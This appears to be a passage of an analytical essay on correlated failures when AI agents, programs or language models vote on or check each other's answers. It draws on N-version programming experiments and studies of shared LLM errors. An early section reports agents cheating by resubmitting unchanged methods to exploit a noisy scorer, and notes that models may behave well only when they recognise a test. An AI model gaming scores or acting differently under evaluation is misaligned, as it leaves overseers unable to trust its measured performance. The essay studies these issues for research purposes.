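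An imperfect check can be least reliable where the laboratory most needs it. Suppose that the laboratory keeps producing derivations until one passes. The check accepts every correct derivation, but it also accepts an incorrect one with probability m. The answer that finally passes is then wrong with probability

θm / (1 − θ + θm)

If a check accepts every correct derivation and 5% of wrong ones (m = 0.05), the chance that the first derivation it accepts is wrong is 2% at a difficulty of 0.30, 31% at 0.90 and 83% at 0.99. On very hard questions, there are so many wrong derivations that the check is likely to accept one before it reaches a correct one.

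The checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer, m, can vary from question to question, as a human reviewer's can, so the checker has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and colleagues make this point about error-detecting code, whose usefulness depends on how often it fails together with the code it checks. If m rises to 0.20 on the questions of difficulty 0.90, perhaps because the checker shares the agents' misconceptions, the accepted answer is wrong 64% of the time.

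Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score from a noisy check. Even without cheating, more attempts make it more likely that a worthless method will pass by luck. If each worthless method has a 1% chance of passing a noisy test, the probability that at least one of 150 will pass is 0.78.

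Testing the winner again on different material removes much of this luck. Chen and colleagues did so with the unseen benchmark and with simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also found that methods optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. Several tests, like two derivations, protect a laboratory best if they miss different errors. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass all of them, so in their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model more aware of being evaluated.

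## How often independently written programs fail together

The cases for and against repetition both depend on how much difficulty varies in practice, which the models do not specify. Software provides the best evidence, because researchers can have many people or AI agents write the same program, then run every version on the same inputs and count how often versions fail together.

### Twenty-seven student programs

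The best-known test of failure independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

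Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs, a failure probability of 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases, so they rejected independence.

Their counts also give the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Averaged over all 351 pairs, two programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million. When one program failed, the chance that another failed on the same input was therefore about 1.8%, 26 times the usual 0.07%. A system that needed only one correct program out of two would still have failed, on average, 54 times less often than a single program, though independence would have predicted a factor of about 1,400.

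Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, put the average failure probability of a three-version system at 0.00004, about 18 times lower than a single program's. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude improvement, but note that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. For example, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, and it failed together with version 3 on 325 inputs. A majority vote among these three would therefore fail on at least 325 inputs, more than version 8 alone.

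Versions 3 and 8 came from one university and version 20 from the other. If the two universities count as two methodologies, the covariance of their difficulty functions is about 0.00001, which accounts for nearly all the joint failures. Littlewood and Miller also calculated a positive correlation for these programs. On average, two programs from different universities failed together on 10.9 inputs, and two from the same university on 14.7. Pairing programs from different universities would have prevented about a quarter of joint failures.

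About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, but programs with the same fault do not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because of limited precision. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this fault, but two or more failed together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson also found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs, could cause failures on the same input. Counting shared mistakes is therefore a poor way to estimate how often programs fail together.

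### The dispute over the students' methods

Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, objected that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this. They pointed to a NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one their critics favoured. That experiment also led researchers to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

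Their reply compares the failure rates in several experiments. The last column of the table below shows how a majority vote among three versions would perform if every version had the average failure probability and failures were independent.

| Experiment | One version fails | Three-version system fails | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
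| NASA, 20 versions | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Kelly, 18 versions | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Kelly's experiment used only 100 inputs, which he may have chosen to check difficult cases, so Knight and Leveson warn that the comparison may be unfair to him. But his figures may be the most relevant for a laboratory with hard questions. A vote among three versions removed only about a quarter of the failures, and would have removed only a third if the versions had failed independently. When single versions fail this often, voting among three helps little, however different the versions are.

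### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models, and had each model attempt the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, and the average program failed 387.44 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. A majority vote among three programs failed 130.99 times on average, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

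By this count the agents look more independent than the students, because their coincident failures were 3.7 times the expected number and the students' were ten times. But the count gives an input on which two programs fail the same weight as one on which eighteen fail. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others both failing on ten more. In that case, when one program fails on an input, another fails on it 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students. Two programs would fail together about one-seventh as often as a single program fails, compared with one fifty-fourth as often for the students.

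The reconstruction also shows which failures the votes removed.

| Number of inputs | Programs that fail on each | Mean failures of one program | Mean failures of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 18 | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| About 11,000 | 1 | 229.9 | 0 |
| Total | | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting removed every failure that only one program made, and most of those came from a single program that failed 10,469 times. On the 419 inputs that many programs got wrong, voting lowered the chance of failure only from 37.5% to 31%. The 11,844 triples that never failed are weaker evidence than they seem, because 10,296 of them had at least two flawless programs, so the vote could not have failed.

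The failures on the 419 inputs trace back to a geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the program to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter.

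Programs in all three languages failed on the 419 inputs. The published counts imply that 5 of the 18 Python programs, 5 of the 13 Pascal programs and 8 of the 17 Rust programs did so. A vote among three programs, one in each language, would fail on those inputs 32% of the time, no better than a vote among three programs chosen at random.

Mixing agents helped only slightly. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same agent and 55% of pairs written by different agents. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent, model or language does not count as using a fundamentally different methodology in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

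None of the 11 admitted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, ever failed, so three Codex programs would have been a better choice than a mixture. But Ron and colleagues could identify the best agent only because they had a reference program to test against.

### Difficulty measured on contest problems

Programming contests let researchers measure a difficulty function directly, because thousands of people write programs for the same problem. In an early measurement of more than six thousand programs for one relatively simple problem, the difficulty function was fairly flat, so pairs of programs would have done nearly as well as if they failed independently.

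In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared old human submissions to three contest problems with programs written by 14 language models. They counted how many programs in each group failed on each test. Their study followed a method that van der Meulen and Revilla had applied to human-written programs in 2008.

In one problem, a sequence is formed by repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program must find the longest such sequence that starts anywhere between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. Almeida and colleagues don't say what these tests have in common, but exactly 3,725 of the possible pairs have i larger than j. Many programmers probably counted upwards from i to j,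 so their programs checked no numbers when i was larger.

If no program failed on the other tests, two human programs would fail together about a third more often than independence predicts. The difficulty function is therefore close to flat, but only because so many programs share a mistake that affects most tests.

Almeida and colleagues also simulated better development by discarding the least reliable programs step by step. Once the average failure probability of the human-written programs had fallen to 0.0001, two programs failed together 168 times less often than a single program failed. The factor would have been 10,000 if failures were independent, so joint failures were about 60 times as common as they would have been with independent failures. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's warning that the independence formula can be badly wrong even for very reliable programs.

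People and models often found different tests hard. Commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time on the 3,725 tests that so many people failed. On a second problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, the models did much worse than people. On 98 of the 99 tests, more than 20% of the commercial models' programs failed, while on most tests between 5% and 20% of the human programs failed.

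### How much mixing helps

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among groups of the remaining programs. They counted a group as correct on a problem only if its majority answers passed every test.

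Voting raised the share of correct results from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the gain expected if programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved only slightly more, 0.44. The next table compares groups of three that shared a model, language or prompt with groups of three that did not.

| What varied | Share of the expected gain, all the same | Share of the expected gain, mixed |
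|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made the most difference, and all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. In groups of five from a single model, the share was only 0.24. This is discouraging for a laboratory whose three agents all run on one model, although the study did not include the largest available models.

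The results also depended on which models were paired. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the expected gain with three programs and 69% with five. One pair of weak models did worse with five programs than with one. No mixture beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time. The strongest mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was right 97% of the time.

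Failures overlapped more on tests at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 71.8% on these edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues had separated the two kinds of test so that difficult edge cases would not dominate the measurement. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, however, such differences in difficulty are part of the effect being measured.

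They also examined roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they judged a grid by overall quantities such as its size and ignored how its cells were arranged. Two derivations with the same misconception could likewise give different answers.

Almeida and colleagues report much larger benefits from mixing languages. On the halving and tripling problem, where programs fail 5 times in 100,000 on average, they paired a model-written C++ program with a model-written Java program. Both programs failed together 44,378 times less often than a single program failed. If their failures were independent, the factor would be only 20,000, so the covariance was negative.

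But each language had more than 3,600 programs that never failed. An average of 5 in 100,000 amounts to only about 900 or 1,000 failures per language across all 5,000 tests. A few faulty programs could account for all of these failures, so the covariance might change sign if the models generated a new set of programs. On a third problem, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another, the same pair of languages gave a factor of 349, where independence predicts 10,000.

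Pairing a person's program with a model's gave more consistent gains. On the halving and tripling problem, at an average failure probability of 0.0001, the improvement was 6,342-fold for mixed pairs, 3,345-fold for two models' programs and 168-fold for two people's programs. On the divisibility problem, at 0.00001, mixed pairs improved 407-fold, human pairs 212-fold and model pairs 119-fold. Even the 407-fold improvement is far below the 100,000-fold improvement that independence predicts.

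One mixed pairing combined human programs with programs written by smaller models that researchers can run themselves, and it showed an improvement of more than 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive. Given the numbers of programs and tests, it corresponds to roughly one coincident failure among more than 200 billion combinations of two programs and a test, so a few more such failures would have reduced it sharply.

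The human programs date from before people routinely used AI to write code. A physicist who now derives a result with an AI assistant may share more of the agents' mistakes than those programmers would have.

Sampling more randomly can also help. Almeida and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0.5 to 1.5. Pairs of model-written programs then overlapped less on two of the problems, but the number of usable programs for the divisibility problem fell from 3,723 to 1,964. Temperature did not affect the improvement from pairing a model's program with a person's.

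Models trained on different material might share fewer mistakes. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) suggests combining Chinese and American models, reasoning that their training texts come from different cultures. His correspondent doubts that any model can avoid the common mistakes in the human code it learned from. Neither offers data, and the experiments above don't compare models by country.

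### Unclear wording or a hard problem

Better wording can prevent only the shared failures caused by misreading a question. The experiments rarely separate these from failures caused by the difficulty of the problem.

Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to subtle errors in geometry and numerical analysis, not to their specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They also asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Jones's correspondent disagrees, arguing from a later analysis of the same programs that many of the common defects involved boundary cases that the specification did not cover.

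Ron and colleagues' own analysis doesn't support their claim that most of the errors in their experiment can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. The circle mistake, which accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, comes from using the wrong formula for a clearly stated condition. They also identify a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which affected programs by one of Google's models. If those are the two programs that failed together on the other ten inputs, ambiguity explains about 2% of the coincident failures.

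Even that classification is debatable. The programs failed because two ways of comparing angles are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson had blamed a very similar mistake, comparing cosines, on the programmers' poor understanding of numerical analysis.

In the contest problems, it can be hard to tell whether a programmer misread the problem or overlooked a case. A programmer who never considers that i might be larger than j could have done either. On the factorial problem, Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed because they did not format their output exactly as the tests required. If so, the function measured as "difficulty" would have little to do with the mathematics. A laboratory therefore cannot use these measurements to work out how much it would gain from better wording.

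### What carries over to research

In these experiments, voting reliably removed mistakes that only one version made. A laboratory can reasonably expect voting to remove a dropped sign or a misused tool when only one agent makes that mistake. The rate at which the remaining mistakes coincided varied between experiments. After one program had failed, a second failure was about eight times as likely among the agents' programs as among the students'. Better practice may lower the rate. Almeida and colleagues cite a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced coincident failures.

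However, most of these experiments leave out the hardest cases. A program that fails on 2% of inputs has less than a 2% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the screening of the students' and agents' programs admits mainly those that fail only on rare inputs. A laboratory without an answer key cannot screen derivations this way.

Nogueira and colleagues also deliberately excluded 824 of their 1,651 problems as too difficult, because fewer than half of the programs written for each one passed even a third of the tests. They argue that failures on such problems reflect what the models cannot do and reveal little about how their strategies differ. This choice is sensible for a study of diversity, but it removes many of the problems on which a majority vote might do harm.

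The factorial problem gives some idea of what happens on hard problems. When two programs came from models at the same temperature setting and one failed a test, the other failed the same test about 87% of the time.

Ron and colleagues' experiment might have looked like a success even if voting had increased failures on the hard inputs. If 30 of the 48 programs had made the circle mistake, instead of 18, and everything else had stayed the same, a single program would have failed on an average of 262 of the 419 inputs, and a majority of three on 288. But voting would still have removed the 230 failures that only one program makes, so the overall average would have dropped from 492 failures to 288.

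## What happens when language models vote on hard questions

Voting among language models, like voting among programs, can improve average accuracy while reducing accuracy on hard questions. Researchers can check for this one question at a time by having a model answer the same question dozens of times and counting how often each answer comes up. From the counts, they can also see how often wrong answers match, which Eckhardt and Lee's model leaves out.

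### What a correlation figure leaves out

Studies of voting usually report the correlation between errors instead of a difficulty function, but one follows from the other. Record each failure as 1 and each success as 0. For two derivations from the same population, the covariance of these numbers is P(both fail) − μ², which equals Var(θ) in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Each number has variance μ(1 − μ), so the correlation is

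ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ))

It is 0 when every question is equally hard, and 1 when every derivation fails on some questions and none fails on the others. It is 0.64 in the earlier example with five inputs and 0.27 in the one with routine, hard and frontier questions.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, turn this correlation into an *effective number of votes*, using a formula from survey sampling:

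effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula is based on how much the share of wrong answers in a group of N varies across questions. If failures were independent, the variance of this share would be μ(1 − μ)/N. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the share varies as much as it would in a smaller group of independent voters. The size of that smaller group is the effective number, which never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes.

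On a set of school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.59 between answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. By their formula, eight of its answers are equivalent to 1.55 independent votes, and 32 are equivalent to 1.67. A single answer was right 79.2% of the time, and a majority vote of 32 answers was right 81.9% of the time.

The other 30 answers still count, because on any one question the 32 answers are separate draws and all of them help to settle which side has the majority. But on some questions the majority is wrong. The effective number of votes doesn't determine how many such questions there are, because it depends only on the mean and variance of θ, not on how much of its distribution lies above 1/2. The table compares two invented laboratories whose derivations have the same error rate and correlation.

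| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | 80%, with θ = 0.55 | 20%, with θ = 0.85 |
| Easier questions | 20%, with θ = 0.05 | 80%, with θ = 0.35 |
| One derivation fails | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Effective votes from three derivations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Majority of three fails | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Majority of very many fails | 0.80 | 0.20 |

More votes would nearly double the first laboratory's error rate and cut the second's by more than half.

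Predicting the result of a vote from a correlation figure also requires assuming a shape for the difficulty function. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If θ follows a beta distribution, the number of failures in a group follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, which is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's model. The mean is μ = a/(a + b) and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), so measuring both determines the whole curve, including the share of questions with θ above 1/2.

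Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on three small models.

| Model | Majority of 32 is right | Prediction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 20.6% |

The beta-binomial predictions were within 1.5 percentage points of the measured values. When Yu and colleagues fitted the curve to four answers per problem on half of the problems and predicted the other half, the error grew to between 3.3 and 4.8 points, still far below the independence formula's 18 to 24 points. Mistral did better than the independence formula predicts because it is reliable on some problems, and voting doesn't lower its accuracy on those. Its answers are wrong more than half of the time, so voting would make it much less accurate if every problem were equally hard for it.

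For Qwen, a and b are about 0.15 and 0.55. Because both are below 1, the curve is high at the two ends and low in the middle, so the model gets most problems right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found the same pattern when language models judged other models' outputs. They had 11 copies of Llama-3.3-70B look for false statements and 11 copies of GPT-4 assess answers, then counted the correct judgments on each item. Both counts had two peaks, one near zero and one near 11. They fitted two beta-binomial curves, one for easy items and one for hard ones. As they added judges, the majority's error rate stayed about level, whereas the independence formula predicted a steady fall. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies this, since voting changes little when θ is close to 0 or 1.

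Without an answer key, a laboratory can't make either kind of prediction for its own open questions.

### Votes on 198 science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that voting harmed two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in a test of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Both models answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, the study compared the accuracy of one answer with the expected accuracy of the most common answer among 64.

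| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the most common answer | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on a question, in percentage points | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on a question, in percentage points | 66 | 70 |

Accuracy fell on most questions, but the average still rose because accuracy on those questions was already low and had little room to fall. If a model picks the right option 20% of the time and a wrong one more often, a large vote can lower its accuracy by at most 20 points. If it picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, a large vote raises its accuracy by 60 points.

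That last case also shows why these percentages are not the share of questions with θ above 1/2. The model is wrong 60% of the time, but voting still helps because the wrong answers are split among three options.

The result for Qwen is fairly solid. The prediction that voting would do harm on at least a third of questions was fixed before 151 of the 198 questions were analysed, and voting did harm on 60.3% of those 151. The Llama result is weaker evidence because the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The count of harmed questions also includes every loss, however small. Both models are far less capable than the agents a laboratory would use in 2026.

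Strong agreement among a model's answers did not reliably mean they were right. On questions where at least three-quarters of Qwen's answers matched, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on the questions where its answers were most divided. The models' own probabilities didn't identify the better answers either. When Qwen gave an answer other than its most common one, it typically still rated the letter it chose more than 780 million times as likely as the next best. The study did not detect higher confidence in Qwen's right answers than in its wrong answers to the same question. Some scheme for weighting votes by confidence might still work, but this result removes the simplest reason to expect that.

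Voting works better with better models. In *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026), the most common answer from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model trained to reason at length, became more accurate as the number of answers grew from 10 to 100. This held on all four test sets shown for the model, including the same set of science questions. *Best-of-∞* also compares ways of choosing among five answers to competition mathematics problems. Taking the most common answer was right about 85% of the time. No other practical method passed 83%, and a perfect selector would have reached 91%.

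These are averages over each test set, so voting could still lower accuracy on many individual questions. Even with unlimited answers, GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer would be right on only 90% of the competition problems. On the other 10%, its most common answer is wrong, and more votes make that answer more certain to win.

### Changing the prompts

If repeated answers share too many errors, one possible remedy is to tell each agent to work differently. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this on 50 olympiad-level problems from the AIMO 3 competition. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times, and a weighted vote picked the answer. Normally, every attempt had the same instructions. In the mixed versions, some attempts were instead told to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply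 a standard technique.

Over 21 runs with the normal instructions, the model solved 39.3 problems on average, with scores between 34 and 42. The mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach ran each mixture only once, so these scores are indistinguishable from the normal ones. When all eight attempts used one of the alternative instructions, the scores were 36, 37 and 39, which suggests the alternatives were, if anything, slightly worse. Switching to a smaller model from the same family, gpt-oss-20b, lowered the average to 31, a drop far larger than any gain from changing the prompt.

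Nitarach argues that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, so the mixtures had nothing to improve. The calculation can't support this, because it estimates a correlation separately for each problem from the numbers of right and wrong attempts. If a problem has both, the result is always −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, that is −0.14 whether one was right or seven were. Measuring correlation that comes from differences in difficulty requires comparing problems with one another.

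Yu and colleagues did compare problems, and found that varied prompts lower the correlation without improving the vote much. They tested five models on 12 sets of questions, comparing one prompt repeated eight times with eight differently structured prompts. The varied prompts reduced the correlation in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and question set, by 16% on average. But this added only 0.29 effective votes, and the vote's accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. The largest exception was the smallest model on a test with two options, where the correlation rose by 90%. The model was guessing, and the varied prompts led it to choose option B 77% of the time.

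Mixing models looks more promising, as it did for the contest programs. Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B with a weaker model that would score 73% on the competition problems with unlimited votes. The best weighting of the two scored 93.3%, compared with 90% for GPT-OSS-20B alone. But they needed the answers to find that weighting. In a fairer test, they chose weights for groups of three models on one year's problems and applied them to the next year's. The group matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 cases.

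The largest possible gain in Nitarach's experiment was from choosing better among the model's answers. According to the competition's organisers, gpt-oss-120b finds the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of 50 problems. The comparison with the 39.3 from voting over eight attempts is rough, since the model has more chances in 20 attempts, but it suggests that the model often produces right answers that are outvoted.

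### Questions that mislead and questions that bewilder

A *plurality vote* accepts the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the derivations give it. Any answer with a majority also wins the plurality, so on the same derivations a plurality vote is right at least as often as a majority vote. How much more often depends on whether the wrong answers match each other.

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, separate two ways in which a question can be hard. A question misleads if it draws many derivations to one particular wrong answer, and bewilders if it scatters them over many. Their measure of *deceptiveness*, δ, compares the right answer with its strongest rival:

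δ = P(leading wrong answer) / (P(right answer) + P(leading wrong answer))

*Bewilderment*, η, is the probability of giving any other wrong answer. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that as the number of votes grows, the plurality is almost certain to be right if δ is below 1/2 and almost certain to be wrong if it is above. Bewilderment affects only how many votes this takes. The limit for a plurality vote therefore depends on whether the right answer is more likely than the most likely wrong answer, and no longer on whether θ is below 1/2.

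Suppose two questions have the same difficulty, 0.7. On the misleading one, one wrong answer has probability 0.6 and another has 0.1. On the bewildering one, seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each.

| | Misleading question | Bewildering question |
|---|---|---|
| One derivation is right | 30% | 30% |
| Deceptiveness δ | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Two derivations agree | 46% | 16% |
| An answer on which two agree is right | 20% | 56% |
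| Three derivations agree | 24% | 3% |
| An answer on which three agree is right | 11% | 79% |
| Most common of very many answers is right | Almost never | Almost always |

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats these two questions as identical. If the group is large, a majority vote nearly always fails on both, but a plurality vote fails only on the misleading one.

The gain from plurality voting can be very large. If the difficulty is still 0.7 but no two wrong derivations give the same answer, the right answer wins as soon as two derivations reach it.

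| Number of derivations | More than half are right | At least two are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

So the pessimistic view needs more than hard questions. It needs hard questions on which wrong derivations converge.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues also tested groups that answer only if enough of their members agree. They asked 50 copies of Llama3-70B to do multiplications without showing any working. Raising the required level of agreement increased the share of accepted answers that were right from 0.61 to 0.88. In another test, a smaller model extracted facts from 500 clinical reports, and the same share rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for the severity of one heart-valve defect. In every case, requiring more agreement left more questions unanswered.

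Much of this improvement could come from the easy questions, where models agree most. Requiring three matching derivations instead of two makes the accepted answer more reliable on the bewildering question in the table above, but less reliable on the misleading one. It also changes which questions get an accepted answer. Suppose a laboratory knew that its question had a difficulty of 0.7 and thought the two types equally likely. Three matching answers would mean an 88% chance that the question was the misleading one, and the answer would be right only 19% of the time.

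### When two derivations agree

The chance that an agreed answer is right can be worked out for any question. Let s be the probability that two derivations give the same answer, given that both are wrong. Two derivations agree on the right answer with probability (1 − θ)² and on a wrong one with probability sθ². So

P(agreed answer is right) = (1 − θ)² / ((1 − θ)² + sθ²)

At a difficulty of 0.7 this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49s). Earlier sections mostly assumed the worst case, s = 1.

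| Chance that two wrong answers match, s | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 65% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 95% | 55% |

At a difficulty of 0.7, the laboratory's confidence in two matching values could therefore reasonably be 16% or 95%, depending on s.

Agreement makes an answer more credible than a single derivation only if

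s < (1 − θ)/θ

When difficulty is below 1/2, the right-hand side is more than 1, so agreement makes an answer more likely to be right unless derivations never fail. On harder questions, agreement helps only if wrong answers rarely match. They must match less than 43% of the time at a difficulty of 0.7, and less than 11% of the time at 0.9.

Suppose that a fraction g of wrong derivations share a misconception that leads them to the same value, while the rest all differ. Two wrong derivations then match only if both share the misconception, so the probability of a match, s, is g². If a tenth of wrong derivations share it, s is 0.01 and agreement is excellent evidence. If half do, s is 0.25, and at a difficulty of 0.7 an answer that two derivations agree on is right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a single derivation. But a very large vote would choose the wrong value, because 35% of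 all derivations give it and only 30% give the right one.

The same calculation applies to the earlier example of questions that a laboratory chooses to repeat, of which 20% were routine, 30% hard and 50% at the frontier. A single derivation was wrong 44% of the time. If wrong answers always match, an answer on which two derivations agree is wrong 41% of the time, so the second derivation adds almost no information. If wrong answers match 60% of the time, the error rate for agreed answers is 30%, and if they match 10% of the time, it is 7%.

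### How often wrong answers match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They did this for every pair of models, using two large collections of multiple-choice results.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Wrong answers match | Match expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
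| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

If s were 0.6 for a question of difficulty 0.7, an answer that two models agreed on would be less credible than one model's answer. If s were 0.42, their agreement would make almost no difference.

Models matched more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. A laboratory that combines the best models from several companies may therefore get less varied errors than it hoped. However, mistakes in the tests' official answers might explain part of the effect. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and the test will count it as a shared error. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's recorded errors than of a poor model's.

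Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. An agent that checks a colleague's derivation against its own could make the same mistake.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites some evidence on stronger models, from an experiment in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions, each worded in several equivalent ways. Their reported accuracy was about 90%, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across the wordings, and most of those were identical in every version. The two models shared such consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Rewording a question can help when a sentence is unclear, but it would have exposed few of these consistent errors.

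*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure shouldn't be read as s, the chance that two failing models choose the same wrong option. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is at least as high as s, and often higher.

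A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, so the vote was almost ten points better than picking a model at random, and it beat 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. A laboratory would do better to use the best model, but it could identify that model with confidence only if it had an answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote failed to select a right answer that some model had given.

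We can learn little about the models from some of their shared failures. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two were about a document the models had not been given, one depended on a court ruling made after their training, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A laboratory can also cause its agents to fail together by leaving a necessary fact out of the question it sends to all of them.

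### From four options to an open derivation

These measurements probably overstate how often wrong derivations match in research. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models that choose among them at random match a third of the time. Test writers also make the wrong options plausible on purpose, which can lead models to the same mistake. A derivation that ends in a formula or a number has no list of options to choose from. In Nitarach's experiment, where answers were whole numbers, wrong attempts tended to scatter over many values.

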